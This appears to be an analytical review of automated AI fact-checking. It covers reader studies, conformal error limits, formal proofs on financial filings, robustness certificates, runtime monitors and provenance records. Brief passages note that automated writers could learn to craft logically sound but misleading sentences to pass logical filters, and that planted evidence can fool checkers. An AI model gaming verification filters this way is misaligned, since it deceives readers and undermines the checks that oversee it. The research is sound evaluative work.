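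Favourable ratings still matter, because newsrooms are unlikely to use a system that their staff distrust. Many of the journalists also pointed out a real weakness when they asked for clearer rules for choosing sources and assessing bias. Altoe and colleagues conclude that such systems should assist journalists, not replace them. That is a reasonable response to the comments, but the study didn't compare assisted journalists with the system working alone.

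### What readers learn from automated checks

If using automated fact checks made readers better at checking claims, they would also become better at catching the system's mistakes. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an improvement lasts. Their system, also called Althea, retrieves evidence from the web and earlier fact checks. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One saw Althea's verdict with its evidence, another used Althea to explore the evidence step by step, and the third read unrelated news. Another 321 people, recruited later, checked claims using any websites or tools they liked. About ten days after the first session, participants judged five new claims without help.

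| Group | Accuracy just after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Step-by-step exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Both groups that used Althea did very well at first, but ten days later they were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. They had also forgotten much of what they learned about the original claims, and the first group's accuracy on those claims fell from 85.2% to 57.5%. People who explored the evidence step by step remembered no more than people who saw a finished verdict.

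People who had searched for themselves did much better on the new claims. That fits the idea that people learn more from doing a task than from watching someone else do it, but the comparison is weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to this group as they did with the others, and fewer than half of its members came back, so those who did may have been unusually careful. The researchers also didn't record which sites this group used, so some members may have asked a chatbot.

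Churina and colleagues mostly used claims that professionals had already checked, and Althea's summaries included the professional verdict. The high initial scores therefore show that people accept good answers but are not evidence that they can catch bad ones. One session with Althea did not appear to make people worse at checking, since they did about as well on new claims as the group that read the news. In a month-long study that Churina and colleagues cite, people's unassisted accuracy declined after they had used an AI system to discuss the news, but only 67 people completed the study.

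Participants who searched for themselves rated their second session 3.5 out of 5, the lowest score for any session. Even if searching builds skill, people may prefer a service that does the work for them. A publisher can't count on more explanations to make its audience better reviewers.

### An explanation needs a reader

In all these experiments, any benefit of an explanation came through a person whom the researchers had paid to read it and make a decision. The results support assisted checking, in which an editor has the same task. They support full automation only if ordinary readers do that task after publication without being asked.

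Suppose a quarter of readers open a source, in line with the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Suppose also, for illustration, that two in five of those notice that the source doesn't support the verdict, and that one in 100 of those who notice report it. Then one reader in 1,000 reports the mistake, and a wrong verdict with 200 readers has an 18% chance of being reported. If the page displayed the evidence and every reader looked at it, the chance would rise to 55%. That is probably too optimistic, because people who have to be shown the evidence may read it less carefully than those who look for it. Still, displaying the evidence is an easy improvement for any service, with or without an editor.

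Supporters of full automation can reply that most readers don't need to check verdicts. A few motivated challengers, such as the minister's press office or the opposition, might be enough, since one good objection can correct a verdict for everyone.

Some indirect evidence supports this reply. Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more, so a hostile reader may well be a careful one. But trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how often people used the evidence. People who searched for themselves in the Althea study did well, which also suggests that determined amateurs can judge claims well. However, Churina and colleagues cite research showing that searching online to evaluate a false claim can make people more likely to believe it.

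None of these experiments let people choose which published verdicts to challenge, so they don't test the reply directly. People's motivation to challenge verdicts also varies. Politicians and companies have staff who will defend them, but a wrong verdict on a home remedy may harm thousands of people without giving any one of them a strong reason to investigate. Challengers with a stake in the result will also object to accurate verdicts.

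Unjustified complaints could become a bigger problem than too few complaints. Suppose three readers examine each of 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that each reader independently doubts right and wrong verdicts as often as the participants in *Show me the evidence* did. About 95 of the wrong verdicts and 544 of the 900 right ones would then draw doubt from at least one reader. Real readers would file far fewer complaints, because complaining takes more effort than choosing "do more research" in an experiment. But if their complaints were split between wrong and right verdicts in roughly these proportions, only about 15% would be justified, and someone who can judge the evidence would have to find them.

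## Whether technical guarantees can replace human approval

Readers catch few wrong verdicts, so supporters of full automation also look for guarantees that hold whether or not anyone reads the explanation. Every such guarantee holds only under certain conditions. Published verdicts look the same whether or not those conditions are met, so a publisher has to know the conditions and how to check that they still hold.

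### A limit on errors among answered claims

A system that can abstain allows the most direct guarantee, a limit on the share of published verdicts that are wrong. The system gives each claim an uncertainty score and publishes a verdict only if the score is at or below a threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, explain how to test a threshold.

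People first establish the correct verdicts for a set of test claims. At the chosen threshold, the system answers *n* of these claims and gets *x* of them wrong. If its true error rate on answered claims is *p*, the chance of seeing *x* or fewer errors is the lower tail of the binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to x

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*. Suppose a publisher wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of answers are wrong, and fixes the threshold before seeing any results. The system then answers 600 of 1,000 test claims and abstains on the rest. If its true error rate were 5%, it would make 30 errors on average.

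| Errors in 600 answers | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 24 | 4.0% | 15.1% | 5.6% |

With 20 errors, the publisher can claim the 5% limit, because a system that exceeded it would have less than a 5% chance of making so few. Twenty is the most errors that would pass, since a system with a true error rate of 5% has a 5.01% chance of making 21 or fewer. With 24 errors, the observed rate is still below 5%, but a system with a true rate of 5% would do as well about one time in seven.

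The publisher has to fix the threshold first because trying ten thresholds gives the system ten chances to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem for testing several thresholds divides the allowed 5% risk among them. With ten thresholds, each would have to pass at 0.5%, which allows at most 16 errors in 600 answers. However, their published algorithm tries every uncertainty score in the test data as a threshold without dividing the risk, so a publisher who copied it could not rely on that theorem.

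The uncertainty score doesn't have to be well calibrated. A poor score makes the system abstain more often but doesn't break the guarantee. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and is no less certain when it is wrong, probably no threshold will pass, so the system can't publish anything.

Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a set of possible verdicts instead of one. It scores how badly each verdict fits a claim. For a 90% guarantee from 99 test claims, the publisher ranks the correct verdicts' scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cutoff. For each new claim, the set includes every verdict that scores at or below the cutoff. On average, at least 90% of these sets contain the correct verdict.

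A publisher might automate only the claims whose set contains a single verdict, but the 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain one verdict and 100 sets miss the correct one. If all 100 misses are among those 400, a quarter of the published verdicts are wrong. A limit on errors among the claims the system answers suits automatic publication better.

*Conformal factuality*, a version for written text, splits a response into statements and removes those that fall below a confidence threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this threshold is set using test responses in which people have marked each statement as right or wrong. The method aims for, say, 90% of the filtered responses to contain no false statements. A service could filter its explanations this way, but removing a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. If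 the system drops "but the number of unemployed people rose", the rest of the paragraph about the minister's claim is accurate but one-sided.

All these methods assume the test labels are correct. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some researchers relax the definition of a correct answer, so incomplete or misleading answers can count as correct. A service could then stay within its 5% limit while misleading far more than 5% of its readers.

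Abstaining from some verdicts doesn't necessarily make the rest more accurate. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a test on 95 claims in which a system withheld six verdicts, three on true claims and three on false ones. On the other 89, it nearly matched the accuracy of the best system that answered all 95. The test is too small to judge the method, but it gives no sign that abstaining helped.

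### When the claims change

The binomial calculation assumes that test claims and future claims are like random draws from the same pool. This assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, often fails for news.

Suppose 500 of the 600 answers were about official statistics, where the system's true error rate is 2%, and 100 were about quotations, where it is 10%. The expected total is 20 errors, just low enough to pass. If an election campaign then raises the share of quotations to half, the system's error rate rises to 6%, although neither the system nor the threshold has changed.

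A new topic is worse, because the test contains no information about it. If a war breaks out and none of the 600 test answers concerned it, the error rate on claims about the war could be 2% or 40%. The system might become less certain and abstain more often, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

Experiments have confirmed both problems. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that when a threshold set on text from GPT-4 was used to filter text from another language model, Qwen3-4B, factual accuracy could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in how common each class of image was could alone break the guarantee.

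If the publisher knows the new mix of claims, it can reweight the old test results to match. Otherwise it needs a new test, so people have to check more claims. It could also set a separate error limit for each topic, but even a system that made no mistakes would need 59 answered test claims per topic to support a 5% limit at 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). By the time people have checked that many claims about a breaking story, many readers will have lost interest in it.

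### Proofs that a verdict follows from its evidence

Another kind of guarantee is a formal proof. A language model translates the claim and the evidence into a formal language, and a program called a solver checks whether the claim follows from the evidence. If it does, anyone can rerun the proof with another solver and get the same result. But the proof guarantees only that the translated claim follows from the translated evidence, not that the evidence is true or that the translations are faithful.

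If a government has opened 30 of 40 promised hospitals and someone says "All the promised hospitals have not opened", most listeners would take it to mean that some are still missing, which is true. A model could instead translate it as "for every promised hospital, that hospital has not opened". One open hospital refutes this, so the solver would return a valid proof that the claim is false, but the proof would be about a different claim from the one most listeners understood.

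Kekatos and colleagues call such a proof a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than having none, because it survives scrutiny that a verdict alone would not. They cite research measuring how often models mistranslate legal reasoning but found no equivalent study for fact checking. One system they describe, Logic-LM, sends the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can correct its formulas. This helps when the solver can't process a formula, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

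Proof systems differ in how much they translate. ProoFVer mostly avoids translation by comparing phrases in ordinary language, but it can't do arithmetic. ExFaKT uses if-then rules to replace a hard-to-find fact with others that are easier to find, and the chain of rules serves as the explanation. Systems that look for a claim in a database of linked facts have trouble refuting claims. Kekatos and colleagues note that people routinely treat a missing link as a sign that the claim is false, when the database may be incomplete.

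### Financial answers checked against company filings

Proofs have worked best on company accounts. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks language models' numerical answers to questions about American companies. These companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each figure with its meaning, period and unit.

VeriFin works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures, period, unit and formula it needs.
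2. The system looks up each figure in the company's filed data.
3. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions, never from the answer it is checking.
4. A solver called Z3 tests whether the answer matches the result to within rounding. If the system can't establish a figure or a formula, it abstains.

For example, one question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in its 2025 financial year. The filing lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, so the only acceptable answer is $62,151 million. An answer of $57,467 million, the previous year's total, would fail.

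Hall and colleagues wrote 600 questions like this one. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 92 of them wrongly. VeriFin accepted none of those wrong answers, while the four other methods tested accepted between 6 and all 92. Kekatos and colleagues misreport the 600 questions as 600 incorrect claims. Across six models' answers to the same questions, VeriFin rejected 1,375 wrong answers and accepted none.

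*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to a wider range of questions, including multi-step financial analyses. The table gives results for both systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers in the first four rows, and five models wrote those in the last row.

| System and questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Abstentions |
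|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFin, 600 totals from filings | 455 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| VeriFin, 67 questions from FinanceBench | 28 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| VeriFin, 403 questions from TAT-DQA | 244 | 0 | 55 | 80 |
| FinVerify, the same 600 totals | 484 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| FinVerify, 357 multi-step analyses | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 |

VeriFin's record of no errors among the answers it accepted is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. With no errors in 455 accepted answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, and with none in the 28 from FinanceBench, it could be as high as about 12%. Of the correct answers in the first row that VeriFin either accepted or rejected, it rejected about one in eleven. In one case, the question was mistranslated, so VeriFin checked a correct figure for 2025 against data for 2026.

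Mistranslations like this rarely let a wrong answer through, because it would have to match the wrong calculation to within rounding. Verdicts on political claims don't have this protection. If a system picked the wrong two months for the minister's claim, unemployment might well have fallen between those months too, and the solver would then confirm the claim for the wrong reason.

The last row is closer to what a general fact checker would face. FinVerify accepted 90 of the multi-step analyses, and 21 of them (23%) were wrong. Guan and colleagues sorted the 190 wrong analyses by cause. In 145, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the answer, and only two contained an error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. One analysis took figures from the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Proving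 that the arithmetic is correct would catch few errors of this kind. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked it, but the gap between 145 and two is so large that evidence probably is the main problem.

Guan and colleagues present FinVerify as an aid to human review. Both systems depend on companies filing tagged data. A statistical office could publish tagged figures too, but there is no comparable source of data on what a politician meant.

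### Sound conclusions that mislead

A verdict can mislead people even when the translation is faithful and the evidence is true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "Tariffs for France will go up 10%". If that is true, then "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. A solver would therefore verify the second statement, but readers would think that tariffs on other countries might rise, which the evidence doesn't support.

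The same statement also proves "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is true. But readers would infer that a cut in interest rates could prevent the tariffs.

These examples are rather artificial, but Chan and colleagues reply that automated writers could learn to produce such sentences to get past logical filters. The argument also applies to ordinary sentences. Proving the minister's unemployment figures correct wouldn't address his suggestion that the government had caused the fall.

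Chan and colleagues suggest asking a language model to list what readers would infer from a claim, then checking each inference with logic. A claim would score lower if the evidence supported fewer of its inferences. They haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that the model could invent inferences or introduce social biases. The method would probably catch some misleading claims, but its results would depend on the model's guess about what readers would infer, which no solver can verify.

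They also doubt that publishing the proof would solve the problem, because users would have to read it and notice the gap between what it proves and what the claim implies.

### Certificates against changes in wording

A verdict shouldn't change because someone replaced "fallen" with "dropped". Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that it won't, for any change within a set declared in advance. If *S* is the set of permitted versions of a claim *x*, and *f* is the system's verdict, the certificate establishes that

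f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S

For text, *S* might contain every version that replaces words with listed synonyms. Ten words with five options each give 9,765,625 versions, too many to test one at a time. One method instead calculates, for each verdict, a range that contains every score it could receive from any version in the set. If the bottom of the range for "true" is above the top of every other verdict's range, no version can change the result. If the ranges overlap, the method returns "unknown", because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, which may not overlap. Exact methods avoid this problem but work only on small networks.

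A certificate establishes consistency, not accuracy. A system that labelled every claim false would earn a perfect certificate.

The declared set also has to include the changes people use to mislead. Kekatos and colleagues argue that people who spread disinformation often leave the material untouched. They present a real photograph as showing a different event, quote someone accurately but leave out the qualifying sentence, or attach a correct statistic to the wrong population. No list of synonyms covers these changes, and existing certification tools can't represent the relationship between a claim, its evidence and its context. Planted evidence can also mislead automated fact checkers.

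### Rules that a monitor enforces

Runtime monitoring records each step a system takes and compares the record with fixed rules, without predicting how the system will behave. For example, a rule might let the system publish a verdict on an economic claim only if it has already opened the official data. If the record doesn't show this, the monitor blocks the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues consider monitoring the most immediately deployable approach in their survey, because it works on systems too complex to analyse in advance, including language models.

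The guarantee covers only whether the recorded steps obeyed the rules, so it fails when the record omits something important. A monitor can confirm that the system opened the unemployment table, but not that it correctly identified which column was seasonally adjusted. Checking rules about meaning, such as "never state an opinion", requires another model to interpret the text, and that model can be wrong.

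Monitoring can help keep errors within a limit when the mix of claims changes. If quotations made up a sixth of the test answers, the publisher could stop automatic publication when their share reaches a quarter. In the earlier example, the error rate would still be 4% at that point. This works only for changes that someone anticipated.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes monitors that predict whether a moving system will break a rule, with a statistical guarantee that holds only if new data differ from the test data by no more than a stated limit. A fact-checking service would have to set a limit on how much next month's news could differ from its test data, and it is hard to see how it could justify the number.

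Kekatos and colleagues also propose a retrieval rule that requires the system to consider every relevant document in a declared set of sources up to a given time. A monitor could then report when the system had missed one. Readers would know exactly where the system had looked, but the rule wouldn't help with false claims that no document in the set contradicts.

### Signed records for photographs and video

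Some of the evidence about an image can come with the file. C2PA, the leading standard for provenance records, lets a camera or editing program attach a digitally signed record of the file's origin and edits. The signature lets others detect later changes to the file or the record. This works only if the signer is honest and has kept the signing key secret.

Such a record could quickly settle some common cases. If a post claims that a photograph shows this week's flood but the photograph's record dates it to 2017, the caption is wrong. But a genuine photograph from this week can still have a false caption, because the record doesn't establish what the picture means. A missing record isn't evidence that a picture is fake, because a screenshot doesn't carry over the original's signature.

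Kekatos and colleagues report, based on formal analysis, that the programs that create and check the standard's records don't always agree on a file's trusted timestamp, which could cast doubt on a genuine record. Schmitt and colleagues note that ordinary compression, resizing or cropping can damage watermarks, which are marks embedded in the content itself.

Provenance records work less well for the text of a fact check. Schmitt and colleagues argue that after several rounds of editing by people and language models, nobody can cleanly tell who wrote what. Current metadata formats also can't adequately represent a verdict that draws on many sources. A record might show which service published an article and when, but not which evidence led to which sentence.

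### From separate guarantees to one verdict

Each of these mechanisms covers one part of the process, but readers care about the final verdict. Suppose a service could limit errors to 5% of claims in each of four steps: interpreting the claim, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and writing the explanation. Up to 20% of its fact checks could then contain an error, and keeping the total within 5% would require a limit of 1.25% for each step. No service can yet do this calculation, because a proof doesn't measure the risk of mistranslation and nobody has established a limit on how often claims are misinterpreted.

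Kekatos and colleagues found no framework that combines guarantees for separate components into a guarantee for the published verdict. Their example is the claim that unemployment in Cyprus fell by 10% in 2025. Once someone has chosen the population, period, measure and edition of the data, existing methods can prove the result from two figures. No method they found guarantees that those choices are right.

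The survey also suggests that researchers have hardly begun to verify whole fact-checking systems. Of the 121 works it covers, 38 concern the system that does the checking. Only four of these apply a method directly to fact checking or related problems. Another 21 describe methods developed for other fields, such as proving that small changes to an input can't fool a network security system. The other 13 are background, such as standards and user studies. The search wasn't exhaustive, and sorting the works into categories required judgment, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture. The field is also changing quickly, and at least 22 of the 38 works date from 2024 or later.

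Researchers have little incentive to close the gap, because doing so wouldn't raise their systems' scores on the usual benchmarks. Kekatos and colleagues found no benchmark with correct derivations to check a system's reasoning against. AVeriTeC scores the evidence a system retrieves, but not whether the verdict follows from it. A system that proves its verdict would therefore get the same score as one that guesses the same label from the same documents. The survey suggests adding a score for valid derivations to an existing benchmark.

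### Automating only what a guarantee covers

A publisher could automate only the claims that a guarantee covers and send the rest to people. The covered claims might be those about a country's main economic statistics that name the measure and the dates. If 200 of 1,000 daily claims met this description and the system kept to a 5% error limit, it would publish 200 verdicts a day, with at most about ten wrong on average. A team that approves 20 verdicts a day could then work only on the other 800 claims. The service would publish 220 verdicts a day instead of 20, and 780 claims would still go unchecked.

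Nobody seems to have measured what share of claims in circulation would qualify for a proof. VeriFin reached a decision on about 80% of questions from FinanceBench and TAT-DQA, but Hall and colleagues had already selected questions that suited it. For about a quarter of the false claims that Glockner and colleagues studied, fact checkers found evidence that ruled out the claim regardless of its source. Fewer would qualify for a proof, because the evidence would also have to be in a form that software can reason with.

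Software would also have to decide which claims are suitable for automated checking, and its mistakes would weaken the guarantee. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, it admits 190 of the 200 suitable ones and 40 of the 800 unsuitable ones. If the system is wrong on 2% of the suitable claims it admits and 40% of the unsuitable ones, about 20 of its 230 verdicts are wrong, or 8.6%. The publisher therefore has to test the selection and the verdicts together, on claims as they arrive.

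Language models' own judgement is a poor basis for the selection. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when they had too little information, and their stated confidence was unreliable.

The same paper points out that when a system passes some cases to another decision maker, the two should be judged on their combined performance. If a system answers 60% of claims with 3% errors, and people decide the harder 40% with 10% errors, the combined error rate is 5.8%, which exceeds a 5% limit even though the system alone meets it. People might also make more mistakes than before, because the claims that reach them would all be difficult.

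Despite these problems, partial automation is the strongest use of technical guarantees. People would still define the range, label the test claims and repeat the test when the news changed, but nobody would approve individual verdicts on claims within the range. The main limitation of partial automation is that the easiest claims to guarantee are often those that readers could look up themselves. The minister's claim would qualify for automation only after someone had decided whether it was about the unemployment rate or the number of unemployed people.
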